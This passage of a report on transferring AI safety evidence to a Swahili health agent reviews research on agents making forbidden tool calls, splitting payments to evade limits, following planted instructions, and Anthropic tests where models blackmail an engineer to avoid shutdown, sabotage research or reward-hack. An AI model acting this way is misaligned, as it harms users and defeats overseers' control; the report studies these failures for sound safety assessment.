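An earlier study, *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026), avoids this last problem by scoring a model's tool calls and final message from the same run. Gupta and colleagues incorrectly describe it as a comparison between chat and tool use. The study tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, as agents in pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and computer infrastructure.

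All six models sometimes made a forbidden tool call and then refused in writing, even when the system prompt told them to check authorisation before calling any tool. This happened 219 times, in about 5% of the runs with harmful requests. Other prompts made it much more common. When the prompt encouraged tool use, 211 of GPT-5.2's 266 written refusals (79%) came with a forbidden call.

The models made the tool calls before writing the final message, so some may have retrieved information, then identified it as harmful and withheld it. That is a partial success if the tool only reads data, but if the tool orders medicine, the pharmacy already has the order by the time the model refuses.

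Under a neutral prompt, Claude made a forbidden call in 20% of runs and the other five models in 67% to 79%. Claude used no tools in 74% of its runs, which explains most of the difference. In runs where a model used at least one tool, all six avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. In four of the six subject areas, the benchmark treated any call to a data tool as forbidden, so a model that used a tool had little chance of passing.

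GPT-5.2's rate of 69% is also far above the 8.0% rate of unsafe tool calls that *RAIL Guard* found for the same model. The two tests used different requests and rules. Neither number measures how often a GPT-5.2 agent would make a mistake in a health service.

In some runs, Cartagena and Teixeira added a separate program that blocked forbidden calls and removed personal data from the results. Under the neutral prompt, the program reduced leaks of personal data by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. The models still attempted forbidden calls about as often as before, although the test could have missed a change smaller than about 10 points. The company could use a similar check, such as pharmacy software that rejects any medicine not on the patient's repeat list. It should count the rejected orders separately, because they show what would happen if the check failed.

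An agent that doesn't call a tool can still do harm. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, gave seven small open models a tool for fetching web pages, along with harmful requests that each named a relevant page. Mistral-7B fetched the page for only 7.8% of these requests. But when it didn't fetch the page, it gave a harmful answer from memory 64.5% of the time, so 67.2% of all its responses were harmful. It would have ranked as the safest of the seven in a test that counted only tool calls.

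### Ordinary requests that break a rule

Those studies used harmful requests, but most patients will make ordinary ones, and an agent can break a rule just by trying to help. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) asked two older open models to transfer money under rules that limited each transaction to $1,000 and banned splitting a payment to get around the limit.

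In one example, a user asked for a transfer of $2,000 and described it as an internal correction. In chat, the model refused because the amount was over the limit, but when it had a transfer tool, it made two payments of $1,000. A health agent might similarly write two prescriptions for a patient who asks for more tablets than one prescription allows.

In chat, Llama 3.1 never gave advice that broke the rules. With tools, it made or attempted a forbidden transfer on 63% of plain requests and 85% of ambiguous ones, but on only 12% of those describing an emergency. Mistral 7B with tools never broke the rules on plain requests but did so on 76% of ambiguous ones. The paper's results also show that Mistral gave unsafe advice in chat, in 2% to 18% of replies to three of the five kinds of request, although the abstract says that both models complied perfectly in chat.

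Yu and colleagues also argue that safeguards can hide misbehaviour. In 100 runs with requests that required arithmetic, Llama attempted a forbidden transfer in 82% and completed one in 41%. This isn't good evidence for their point, because the simulated bank blocked forbidden transfers in half of the runs and allowed them in the other half. If Llama behaved the same way in both halves, we would expect its completion rate to be half its attempt rate. The advice to count attempts is still sound, since the completion rate alone would make Llama look twice as safe as it was.

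### Why tools weaken refusals

Gupta and colleagues measured the internal refusal signal of five models in both chat and tool use. The signal was weaker in tool use for every model except Llama. In all five, a weaker signal predicted unsafe tool calls, with an AUC between 0.76 and 0.86, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Restoring the signal to its chat level prevented 13% of the unsafe calls in Llama, 20% in Mistral, 24% in Qwen and 34% in Command-R. It prevented 90% in Gemma, which made few unsafe calls to begin with. In most of these cases, the model stopped calling the tool. At least 80% of the calls the models still made remained unsafe. The signal seems to affect whether a model acts much more than how safely it acts. Strengthening it further did not solve the problem, because any setting that removed nearly all unsafe calls also removed most of the useful ones or made the output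 unreadable.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Specifications Matter*, address the objection about rewording by giving the model identical requests in both settings. Llama 3.1 8B refused 58% of the harmful requests as a chatbot and 3% as an agent. To find out why, the researchers built up the agent's input in stages, adding a description of its role, then instructions for using tools, and finally the tool definitions. At each stage, they again used AUC to measure how well the refusal signal separated harmful requests from harmless ones.

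| Input | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.927 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| With role and tool-use instructions | 0.891 | 0.863 | 0.885 |
| With tool definitions as well | 0.740 | 0.786 | 0.815 |
| Same definitions, rewritten as plain text | 0.885 | 0.845 | 0.898 |
| Original format, with nonsense words | 0.776 | 0.770 | 0.827 |

The tool definitions reduced the separation the most, mainly because of their format. Developers usually write them in a structured code format, with brackets and labelled fields. Rewriting the definitions as plain text restored much of the separation, while replacing the meaningful words with nonsense and keeping the format made little difference. Pan and colleagues suggest that models learn during training to treat this format as a cue to act.

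They used this result to build a safeguard that first shows the model the request with plain-text tool descriptions and asks whether the request would be unsafe. Only requests that pass go on to the normal agent. Across four models, the average refusal rate for harmful requests rose from 23.8% to 70.6%. With tool descriptions in the usual format, the same check reached only 45.0%, so the extra check accounts for some of the improvement and the plain text for the rest. The gain was smaller for GPT-5.4 mini, which went from 38.6% to 57.4%. The company could add this safeguard without retraining the model, but would need to test it on Swahili requests, including harmless ones.

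The effect also appears in other models. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that showing a model the tool definitions lowered refusals in all eight models tested, and that telling the model to make a tool call lowered them further. The models still represented harmful requests internally as harmful, even when they didn't refuse them, as also happens with some low-resource languages.

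### Testing agents in nine languages

The government institutes behind the ten-language chat exercise later ran a similar one for agents. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave two models 156 tasks each in English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. The tasks covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Kenya contributed ten of the fraud tasks.

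Some tasks asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless, but the agent came across planted instructions while doing them. The rest were harmless but easy to do unsafely, such as sending information to somebody who shared a name with another contact. This last type is probably the most relevant to the Kenyan service, where two patients might have the same name or share a phone.

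Model A passed 46% of tasks on average, ranging from 33% to 57% across languages. Model B passed 23% on average, ranging from 14% to 35%. The UK AI Security Institute's summary, *International joint testing exercise*, puts the highest score for any combination of model and risk type at about 60% to 70%, compared with about 99% in the chat exercise.

The two models' combined pass rate was only slightly higher in English (about 40%) than the average across all the languages (roughly 35%). There were only 312 English results, so chance alone could move the English figure by about 5 points. Model A did better in English than in other languages on the whole, but Model B didn't. Model A did better than Model B in every language, which again suggests that the model matters more than the language.

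These pass rates don't show how much safety the models lost by becoming agents. The two exercises tested different models, even though both reports use the names "Model A" and "Model B". They also covered different harms, and the agent exercise had far fewer tasks. Seah and colleagues say the comparison may be "directionally" informative, which seems fair.

The agent exercise also defined a pass differently. An agent failed if it refused a harmless task or, on some tasks, if it couldn't get the tools to work. About 30% of the harmless tasks in English ended in an execution failure. Tasks that reviewers couldn't assess still counted in the total, which lowered the pass rate further. Model A's 54% failure rate therefore includes many failures that harmed nobody. The company should report harmful actions, refusals of harmless tasks and technical failures separately, because each needs a different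 remedy.

The set-up may also have influenced the results. All the tools were simulated, and some agents appeared to notice. One created a false identity and used it to apply for a US Social Security number, while advising the user to treat such simulations "responsibly and ethically". Some agents also ignored planted instructions only because they treated them as ordinary text on a website or in a Twitter profile, so a more realistic attack might have worked.

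Translation caused problems that wouldn't arise in a chat test. A tool has a name, a description and labelled inputs, and the teams had to decide which of these to translate. If they translated a name in the task but not in the tool, the call could fail. The Kenyan company can avoid this by testing with the definitions it will use. If its pharmacy software has English labels, the agent will have to match Swahili messages to them, so the test should include that step.

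The model judges were also less reliable on agents. On average, one disagreed with human reviewers on about 23% of tasks and the other on about 28%. In most languages they were too lenient, for instance passing an agent that had started a harmful task and then paused to ask a question. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. In the chat exercise, Swahili was among the languages with the least disagreement, at 5% or less. The exercises used different judges, but the company shouldn't assume that a judge that works on Swahili conversations will work on Swahili agents. It would need Swahili-speaking reviewers to grade a sample of full agent records, including every tool call.

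### Whether safety training in chat can carry over

Developers do most of their refusal training in chat because examples are easier to write and grade there. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, reports that this training wasn't enough for Claude 4 models, which sometimes took drastic actions as agents in tests with fictional scenarios. In one test, a model reads company emails, learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair, and can use the affair to blackmail the engineer.

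The researchers concluded that such behaviour came mainly from a gap in safety training, rather than from later training accidentally rewarding it. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chat without tools, which had worked well enough while people mainly used the models for chat. They think that in an unfamiliar agent scenario, the model fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AI. One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

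They then tried several kinds of extra training on Claude Sonnet 4. The table shows how often the resulting models took the harmful action, averaged over scenarios about blackmail, sabotaging research and framing somebody for a crime.

| Extra training | Harmful actions |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Close copies of the test scenarios, in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
| Close copies, with answers that explain the ethical reasoning | about 3% |
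| A set of these nearly three times as large | about 1% |
| Chats advising a user about the user's own ethical dilemma | about 1% |
| The same chats without the final rewrite of the answers | 19% |

Training on about 10,000 examples of almost exactly the right behaviour reduced harmful actions by only a third. Training on the advice chats reduced them far more, even though the chats contained no tools and the user, not the model, faced the dilemma. The chats matched the largest set of close copies with about one twenty-eighth as much text. Kutasov and colleagues say in their introduction that the chats reduced the rate of harmful actions "to zero", but their later figures imply about 1%.

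The effect of the training depended mostly on the quality of the answers. In the last step of preparing the advice chats, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's document on how the model should think and behave. Without that step, the training had little effect. Chat training can therefore carry over to agents, but the same kind of conversation gave a rate of 1% or 19% depending on how well the answers were explained. Without results from agent tests, a supplier's statement that it trained its model on ethical conversations is weak evidence of how the model will behave as an agent.

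### Why passing a practised test is weak evidence

A model trained on the close copies may do well on the test because it has learned to behave safely in general or because it has learned to handle that type of scenario, and the test can't distinguish between the two.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the test scenarios resemble 5% of the situations in which an agent might do serious harm, and that the model acts badly in 22% of all such situations. Training on close copies reduces the rate to 1% in the situations that resemble the test and changes nothing elsewhere. The overall rate is then

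0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 22% ≈ 21%

The measured rate is 1%, but the real rate has barely changed. The developer is worse off in one respect, because the test can no longer detect the problem.

A milder version of this happened in practice. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar to the blackmail test, and the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have this training. In the experiments on Sonnet 4, training on the advice chats produced the best overall result on a broader automated assessment. That result is better evidence than the 1% on the original scenarios because the assessment covered situations unlike the training.

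A buyer who sees a near-perfect score on an agent test should ask whether the developer trained on similar scenarios. The same concern applies to the buyer's own tests. If the buyer finds that the agent orders the wrong strength of a medicine and adds examples of that mistake to the agent's training data or system prompt, it needs to test new cases with other medicines to find out whether the fix worked.

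### Mixed results from other training experiments

Adding tools to the training conversations also helped, even when the tools had no use. Anthropic took chat exercises in which a user makes a harmful request and added tool definitions and more varied system prompts, without changing the request. Models then improved faster on the agent scenarios. *Teaching Claude Why* says in its introduction that this "substantially" reduced misbehaviour, but its results section calls the improvement "small but significant". The result fits Pan and colleagues' finding about format, since a model trained to refuse when tool definitions are present may stop treating them as a cue to act. But Anthropic also changed the system prompts, so the tool definitions may not explain all of the improvement.

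Nawal and colleagues tested whether training on plain refusals transfers to tool use. They trained each of seven models on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless requests with normal answers, without any tool calls. In three models, this reduced how often the model fetched a page for a harmful request, and the models still fetched at least 94.9% of pages for harmless ones.

| Model | Fall in harmful requests that led to a tool call |
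|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 61.5 points |
| Hermes-3 | 54.8 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.6 points |

Results for the other four models were unclear. Llama-3.2-3B made fewer harmful calls but also used the tool for only 80.7% of harmless requests. Granite and Mistral-7B stopped using it for harmless requests altogether, and Qwen2.5 produced strings of repeated tool-call code. The researchers call this a pilot because they ran the training once per model and the tool could only read web pages. It shows that written refusals can carry over to tool calls and that the training can break a model's ability to use tools.

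In November 2025, Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that a model which learned to cheat on coding tasks then began to misbehave in other ways, including sabotage. Safety training with ordinary chat prompts made the model behave well in chat-style tests, but it still misbehaved on agent tasks. More varied safety training worked better.

These results are less contradictory than they seem. The November experiment started with a model that had already learned to misbehave, while Kutasov and colleagues were filling a gap in a model's training. The advice chats also taught reasons for behaving well, whereas ordinary refusal training mostly teaches a response to a type of request. But nearly all the positive evidence comes from Anthropic's tests of its own models. The researchers warn that other companies' models may respond differently and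 that they can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations they didn't test.

In newer models, agent behavior can still change in ways that chat results don't predict. Anthropic describes Claude Sonnet 5 as comparable overall to Sonnet 4.6 in conversations about potentially harmful requests. As a coding agent, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably, but it also refused more legitimate ones.

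The company should therefore ask its supplier for results from agent tests on the exact model it plans to use, and ask whether the model's safety training included tool use. Even excellent answers would leave out much of what could go wrong in Kenya. Anthropic's scenarios cover blackmail, sabotage and false accusations, but a model that would never do any of these could still send a child's prescription to the wrong patient. To learn how often that happens, the company has to test the agent on realistic orders in Swahili, with its own system prompt and a simulated copy of the pharmacy software, and compare every order with the patient's record.

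## Arguing that the new setting is similar enough

The company can't test its chatbot on every question a Kenyan patient might ask, so part of its case for launching will depend on the tests it ran in English. A similarity argument is an argument that a safety result holds in the target setting because that setting is like the source in every way that matters. It has four premises:

1. The evidence supports the claim in the source setting.
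2. The company has listed every difference between the settings that could affect the claim.
3. For each difference, the company has either shown that it doesn't matter or measured its effect and adjusted for it.
4. The differences don't combine to cause failures that no single difference would cause.

The result transfers if all four premises are true. If any of them is false, the chatbot might still be safe in Kenya, but the English tests don't show that it is. Buhl and colleagues describe a safety case as starting from the assumption that the system is unsafe, so the company has to defend every premise.

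### Whether the claim holds in English

Kaur names three conditions that a safety test must meet to support conclusions about real use. It must have enough prompts to detect the problem, the prompts must represent what users will send, and the results must reflect how the model behaves on other prompts. The company's English tests may already fail the second condition, because the prompts came from researchers and paid testers. Even applying the results to English-speaking patients would require a similarity argument.

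There is no point in arguing that a score transfers to a new setting, such as Swahili, if it means little in the original one. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examined R-Judge, a benchmark in which models judge whether records of agents' actions are safe. A program that always answers "unsafe" would score 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results, even though all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

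The company can reply by narrowing its claim to what it tested, such as written English questions about common medicines. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) treats the users, environments and conditions of a test as part of the claim. A narrower claim is easier to support in English, but it leaves more differences between the tests and the Kenyan service.

### Whether the list of differences is complete

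A list of differences between two settings can leave out one that matters because nobody thought of it. *TukaBench* (2026) tested models on jailbreak prompts for African languages, including Swahili. Switching from English to an African language didn't consistently make models less safe, but prompts with local cultural content exposed more failures than translated English prompts did. A company that listed "language" as a difference, tested translated prompts and found no change could decide too early that language doesn't matter.

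The company needs to list only the differences that affect safety. *Effect heterogeneity and variable selection for standardizing causal effects* (2016) describes a method for applying study results to a new population. The method includes every cause of the outcome that is more or less common in that population. Patients in the two countries may use different brands of phone, but the brand probably doesn't affect whether a dose is correct. The child's age probably does, so it belongs on the list if Kenyan patients ask about infants more often. The method also includes any link between the population and the outcome that the researchers can't rule out, so a difference stays on the list if the company is unsure whether it affects safety.

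This rule shortens the list but can't prove that the list is complete. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that predicting an agent's behaviour across many situations requires extensive evidence from a wide variety of situations, partly because a few serious lapses can change the overall verdict. The company can make its task easier by limiting what the agent can do. An agent that can only repeat a prescription already in the patient's record has fewer ways to fail than one that can order any medicine.

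### Adjusting for a different mix of questions

In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) worked out when researchers can apply a result from one population to another. They point out that researchers usually list reasons a result might not transfer and rarely state the assumptions under which it would, because "threats are safer to cite than assumptions".

In their simplest example, a trial in Los Angeles measures the effect of a treatment at each age. New York's population is older. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, researchers can estimate the overall effect in New York by weighting the Los Angeles results to match New York's mix of ages.

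The company can do the same with kinds of question by multiplying each kind's share in Kenya by its unsafe rate in the English tests and adding the results. With 60% everyday questions and 40% medication questions, this gives the 0.86% calculated earlier. The company would need to count how many questions of each kind Kenyan patients ask, but it wouldn't need new safety tests.

The calculation is valid only if the unsafe rate for each kind of question is the same in both settings. Pearl and Bareinboim show such assumptions in a selection diagram, where arrows show what affects what and squares mark where the two populations might differ. If no square points to the outcome, the researchers are assuming that the rate for each kind of question stays the same. If squares point to everything, they have no reason to think any result transfers. Researchers have to draw the diagram from knowledge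 of how the differences arise, because the same data can fit two diagrams that require different calculations.

### Choosing groups that capture the risk

In a second example, the researchers recorded people's language skills but not their ages. Language skill doesn't affect how people respond to the treatment, but it tends to increase with age. New Yorkers and Angelenos with the same skill might differ in age and therefore respond differently to the treatment. If so, reweighting by skill would give the wrong answer.

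"Medication question" could be the same kind of stand-in. In this invented example, the model is equally safe in both settings on each type of medication question:

| Medication questions about | Unsafe rate | Share in English tests | Share in Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults' doses | 1% | 80% | 40% |
| Children's doses | 6% | 20% | 60% |
| All medication questions | | 2% unsafe | 4% unsafe |

The overall unsafe rate in Kenya would be 0.6 × 0.1% + 0.4 × 4%, or 1.66%, nearly twice the 0.86% the company predicted. The company could avoid this error by treating children's doses as a separate stratum.

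Reweighting can also introduce an error where there was none. Patients in Kenya might ask exactly the same questions as the English testers, while the people sorting the Swahili messages count any mention of a tablet as a medication question. The company would then see the medication share rise from 10% to 40% and raise its estimate from 0.29% to 0.86%, although the risk had not changed.

A third problem arises when the treatment changes which group people belong to. Pearl and Bareinboim's example is a biological marker that changes when people take a drug. In a chatbot, one such group might be patients who ask again because the first answer was unclear. If the chatbot's Swahili is confusing, this group will grow, and researchers couldn't learn by how much from English conversations or a survey of Kenyan clinics. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*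 (2026) similarly argues that what people type into a language model can depend on its earlier replies, the interface and the way they work, so past conversations alone can't predict future ones.

Sorting conversations by the patient's first message avoids much of this problem, because the patient writes it before the chatbot replies. To learn what happens later in the conversation, the company needs to observe people using the new chatbot.

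### Where reweighting fails

A new language can change the unsafe rate for every kind of question, because the model receives different text for the same request. The effect also depends on the model, as the opposite results for Grok and OpenAI's models showed. Reweighting therefore can't turn English rates into Swahili ones. It might work for English-speaking patients in Nairobi, who may differ from the testers mainly in what they ask. It could also work between two groups of Swahili speakers if the company had Swahili rates for each kind of question and dialect made no difference.

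New users are less of a problem if the company's strata capture everything about them that affects safety. Reweighting the test results fails if patients leave out details that testers supplied, or if the same answer is more dangerous for them. The company can add strata for pregnant patients or for questions that omit the child's age, but it needs test results for each new stratum.

The company can't use reweighting to account for new tools, because it has no unsafe rate for orders. Adding tools may also change the rates for requests the company has already tested, because a model can refuse a request in chat and still make the tool call.

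Reweighting doesn't work for deliberate attacks either, because it needs fixed shares and attackers choose what to send.

### Differences that combine

The prescription tool may be unsafe in Swahili even if the company finds Swahili acceptable in a chat window and the tool acceptable in English, because the effects of separate differences don't always simply add together. About a third of the prompts that Koyejo and colleagues compared were harder in Swahili than the language's general effect would predict.

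In a hypothetical example, a model chooses the wrong medicine 1% of the time in English chat, 2% in Swahili chat and 3% in English with the tool. In Swahili with the tool, the rate would be 4% if the two increases add and 6% if they multiply. It could be higher still if the combination removes a safeguard. For example, a patient using Swahili chat may notice that the chatbot has misunderstood the name of a medicine, but with the tool, the agent might order the wrong medicine before the patient sees anything.

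The company plans to launch only one combination of the differences, so it can test that one directly. Testing every combination would be impractical, because ten differences, each either present or absent, give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. With a direct test, the company relies less on similarity, and the English results serve mainly to justify a smaller test. It can also make the changes in stages, starting with Swahili advice and adding the tool after that works.

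### Which measures of similarity predict safety

A supplier might argue that it needn't test a model in a new language because the language closely resembles one already tested, or because the model was trained on plenty of text in it. Kaur borrows a rule from medicine that such indirect measures are valid only if they predict the real outcome in the target population. Several of these measures have some evidence behind them, but none is reliable enough to replace a test.

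The amount of text available in a language poorly predicts how often different models will comply with harmful prompts in that language. The figures below, from *How I Aligned Your Model*, show the compliance rates of four open models on translated harmful prompts.

| Language | Llama-70B | Olmo-32B | Apertus-8B | Qwen-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 11.9% | 4.1% | 6.3% | 0.3% |
| Chinese | 12.2% | 7.5% | 15.0% | 0.2% |
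| Czech | 1.7% | 11.3% | 9.5% | 0.2% |
| Amharic | 5.0% | 3.9% | 7.8% | 0.9% |

Amharic has far less text than the other three languages, but Qwen was the only model that was least safe in Amharic. Llama was about seven times as likely to comply in English as in Czech. The Amharic results are somewhat uncertain because the percentages leave out garbled replies, which some models produced often.

The amount of text in a language predicted safety better within a narrower group of languages. Among the African languages in *TukaBench* written in the Latin alphabet, models complied with and misunderstood fewer harmful prompts in those with more text. Swahili had the most text of any African language tested and consistently low rates of compliance. This is encouraging for the company, but the benchmark tests jailbreaks, not medical advice.

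Another possible measure is how distant a language is from English. *Lost in Translation? A Comparative Study on the Cross-Lingual Transfer of Composite Harms* (2026) reports that models refused harmful prompts less than half as often in Indian languages as in European ones. But the European figures came from another team's study, which used larger models. The paper's own models refused 39.3% of prompts even in English, compared with over 80% for the larger models in the European languages, so much of the drop may have nothing to do with language.

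The paper's figures for successful attacks are more convincing. The success rate was 4.7% in English, close to the European figures, and four to five times as high in Gujarati and Kannada. But Gujarati belongs to the same broad language family as English and Kannada doesn't, so language family wouldn't have predicted that attacks would succeed about equally often in both.

A model's general ability in a language may be a more useful guide to its safety there. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) found a correlation of −0.70 between models' accuracy in each language and their unsafe rates there, meaning that higher accuracy tended to go with safer behavior. The calculation pools several models, so part of the correlation may arise because better models are both more accurate and safer. A company that has already chosen its model needs to know whether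 accuracy predicts safety across that model's languages. Accuracy predicted safety less well for Claude Sonnet, for which English was one of the least safe languages. The study also found a large difference in safety between two sizes of the same Qwen model, so models from one family shouldn't be assumed to be equally safe.

A model can look safe because it understands requests poorly. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) found that this often happened in Yoruba. In the same tests, Gemini 2.0 Flash understood the requests well and resisted attacks in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin.

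A shared refusal mechanism isn't enough either, since the models Wang and colleagues tested had one and still complied with most harmful prompts in Yoruba.

Some safety results predict others. Koyejo and colleagues looked for patterns in which harmful requests models refused and found one dominant factor, over seven times as strong as the next. Models that refused one type of harmful request generally refused the others. In a second set of prompts, the factor was only 3.3 times as strong as the next, just above their cut-off of 3. This gives some support for applying refusal results to a new type of harmful request, but not to errors that don't involve refusal, such as giving a wrong dose in answer to a legitimate question.

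*Safety, or Just Capability?* also found a correlation of 0.72 between models' scores on a jailbreak test and on AgentHarm, which tests agents. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests. Other agent tests ranked the same models differently, and *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) also found contradictory rankings. An apparent trade-off between R-Judge and AgentHarm scores, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, disappeared when the researchers tested 18. A supplier whose similarity measure is based on only a few models could be relying on a coincidence.

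The equation that Koyejo and colleagues used gave the best predictions for an untested language, but it ranked responses and couldn't estimate the rate of unsafe responses in Swahili. A measure that predicts safety now may also stop doing so once developers try to raise their models' scores on it. In Pearl and Bareinboim's example, once cholesterol is known to predict heart disease, companies develop drugs to lower it, and researchers then have to check whether lower cholesterol still means less disease. Similarly, if suppliers train models to do well on Swahili exams, scores could rise without any improvement in safety.

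### Analogies in safety cases

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* describes an argument much like the one the company would like to make: "System X is similar to System Y, which is safe". In the paper's example, a new diagnostic tool uses the same architecture and data checks as one that hospitals have used safely for two years. Only the interface has changed, so the developer infers that the new tool is safe too.

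The paper recommends such analogies for early assurance, when little evidence is available, and warns that they weaken as systems or their contexts diverge. The developer has to explain why the similarities matter for safety. In the diagnostic example, saying that "only the interface" has changed may hide an important change, since a new interface can alter what doctors type and how they read the answer.

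The developer also has to show that the older system is safe. In a review of 112 studies, researchers found that arguments that a system is "no worse than the baseline" often didn't establish how safe the baseline was or set a limit on failures. They recommend stating the comparison system, any thresholds, and the changes that would require a new assessment. One of their own examples falls short of this advice. The argument for accepting the new model is that it matches ChatGPT and Gemini on safety benchmarks, but a product can be widely used without being safe.

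### Similar models under the EU code

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has more exact conditions. The code is voluntary, and the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the signatories. For the most advanced models, its safety chapter covers large-scale risks, including weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. A developer can do less work on one of these risks if its model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a safe reference model.

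The reference model has to meet three conditions:

- It was on the market before the code's publication on 10 July 2025, or it has been through the full risk assessment, with an acceptable result and a report to the EU's AI Office.
- The developer knows enough about its design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The code assumes this for the developer's own models.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to think that its risks are unacceptable.

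The developer then compares the new model with it:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, within a negligible margin. Lower is better here because the benchmarks measure dangerous abilities. The developer may disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
- No known difference between the models, and nothing else, gives reasonable grounds to expect a material increase in risk.

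The developer must also leave a safety margin for measurement errors and missing information. If the reference model later no longer qualifies as one, the developer has six months to find another or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped.

In return, the developer doesn't have to arrange independent external evaluation for that risk. The developer also doesn't have to publish summaries of its safety framework and model report, according to the online guide *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

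The code is weakest in allowing an older model to serve as a reference without a full assessment. The first premise of the similarity argument then rests partly on an absence of known problems. The requirement to know both models well is stricter, and the company in Kenya couldn't meet it for a model it uses only through an API.

These rules are for comparing two models rather than two settings, and they don't cover risks like a wrong prescription, but their logic is still useful. Under the code, the same model with different tools is a different version, so evidence about the version without tools wouldn't automatically apply to the version with them. If the company applied the code's conditions to its two settings, it would fail the first comparison, because the prescription tool creates a new way to cause harm.

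### Bridging studies for medicines

Drug regulators have dealt with a similar problem for decades. When a company wanted to sell a medicine in a new region, regulators there often asked it to repeat most or all of its trials. Regulators and industry bodies from Europe, Japan and the United States agreed on an alternative, which the FDA published as *Guidance on Ethnic Factors in the Acceptability of Foreign Clinical Data* (1998). The European Medicines Agency's page *ICH E5 (R1) Ethnic factors in the acceptability of foreign clinical data* lists the guideline as current.

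The company must first assemble a complete set of evidence that meets the new region's standards, wherever the trials took place. It then assesses how sensitive the medicine is to differences between populations. These include biological factors, such as genetics and body weight, as well as diet, medical practice and whether patients take medicines as prescribed. If doubts remain, the company runs a limited study in the new region, called a bridging study, to test whether the foreign results apply there.

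The size of the study depends on the doubts:

| Situation | What the new region may need |
|---|---|
| The medicine isn't sensitive to population differences, and medical practice and trials are similar | Possibly no bridging study |
| The medicine is sensitive, but the populations are similar and related medicines have a good record in both | Possibly no bridging study |
| The medicine is sensitive and the populations differ, but medical practice is similar and the type of medicine is familiar | A study of the medicine's effect on the body, such as a change in blood pressure |
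| The right dose is in doubt, medical practice differs or the type of medicine is unfamiliar | Usually a controlled clinical trial |

If the bridging study finds similar results, the company can use the foreign evidence in the new region. If patients there need a different dose to get the same results, the company can often still use the evidence and adjust the dose. If the study fails to confirm that the medicine is safe and effective, the company has to run more trials. A study large enough to show that a medicine works may be too small to reveal side effects. The guidance suggests about 300 patients to assess serious side effects that occur in around 1% of patients.

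Regulators consider a medicine riskier to transfer to a new population if a small change in dose has a large effect, or if patients are likely to take it alongside many others. But the guidance warns that no single property predicts how sensitive a medicine will be to the change. There is no established list of such properties for language models, though an unsafe rate that changes sharply with small changes in wording is a plausible equivalent of a narrow range of safe doses.

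Regulators with little experience of accepting foreign data may also ask for a bridging study of a medicine that isn't sensitive. Asking for a similar study seems a sensible default for language models, because there is little experience to draw on and a supplier can replace the model within months, whereas a medicine stays the same substance in every country.

The three practices ask for different things beyond resemblance:

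| Practice | What people compare | What they need beyond resemblance |
|---|---|---|
| Analogy in a safety case | Two systems | Evidence that the first is safe, and reasons why the similarities matter |
| "Similarly safe or safer" status | Two model versions, one risk at a time | An accepted reference model, no new route to harm, benchmark results, detailed knowledge of both models and a safety margin |
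| Bridging study | One medicine in two populations | Complete evidence from the first region, knowledge of what could change the effect and often new data from the second |

Bridging studies are the closest match for the company's problem, because they keep the product fixed and change the population.

### Where the argument breaks for the Kenyan service

The company needs to judge medical advice and medicine orders separately.

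| Premise | Advice in Swahili | Ordering medicines |
|---|---|---|
| The claim holds in English | Partly, for testers' questions | No, because the English chatbot couldn't place orders |
| The list of differences is complete | Unknown until Kenyan clinicians and patients have reviewed it | Unknown until pharmacists have reviewed it too |
| Each difference is harmless or adjusted for | No, because the company has no Swahili results for this model | No |
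| The differences don't combine | Untested | Untested |

For advice, the argument fails at the third premise. The company can adjust for the larger share of medication questions, but it can't adjust for Swahili without Swahili results. For orders, the argument fails at the first premise because there is no English result to transfer.

The company could repair the argument for advice by running its own bridging study. It would ask the finished chatbot matched medication questions in English and Swahili, add questions written by Kenyan patients, and have Kenyan clinicians grade all the answers by the same rules. Before starting, it would decide how many unsafe answers and how large a difference from the English results it would accept.

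If the Swahili results fall within both limits, the company can give its English results some weight for similar questions the study didn't include. If the chatbot fails mostly because it confuses Kenyan brand names, the company can give it a list of local medicines, much as a drug company adjusts a dose, and retest it on brands that weren't in the first test. If the failures are more varied, the company needs a full set of Swahili tests.

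A bridging study wouldn't be enough for orders, because it relies on complete evidence from the first setting, which the company doesn't have. The company would have to test the prescription tool from the beginning, and it might as well do so in Swahili.

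## How many tests each group needs, and what to do where they run short

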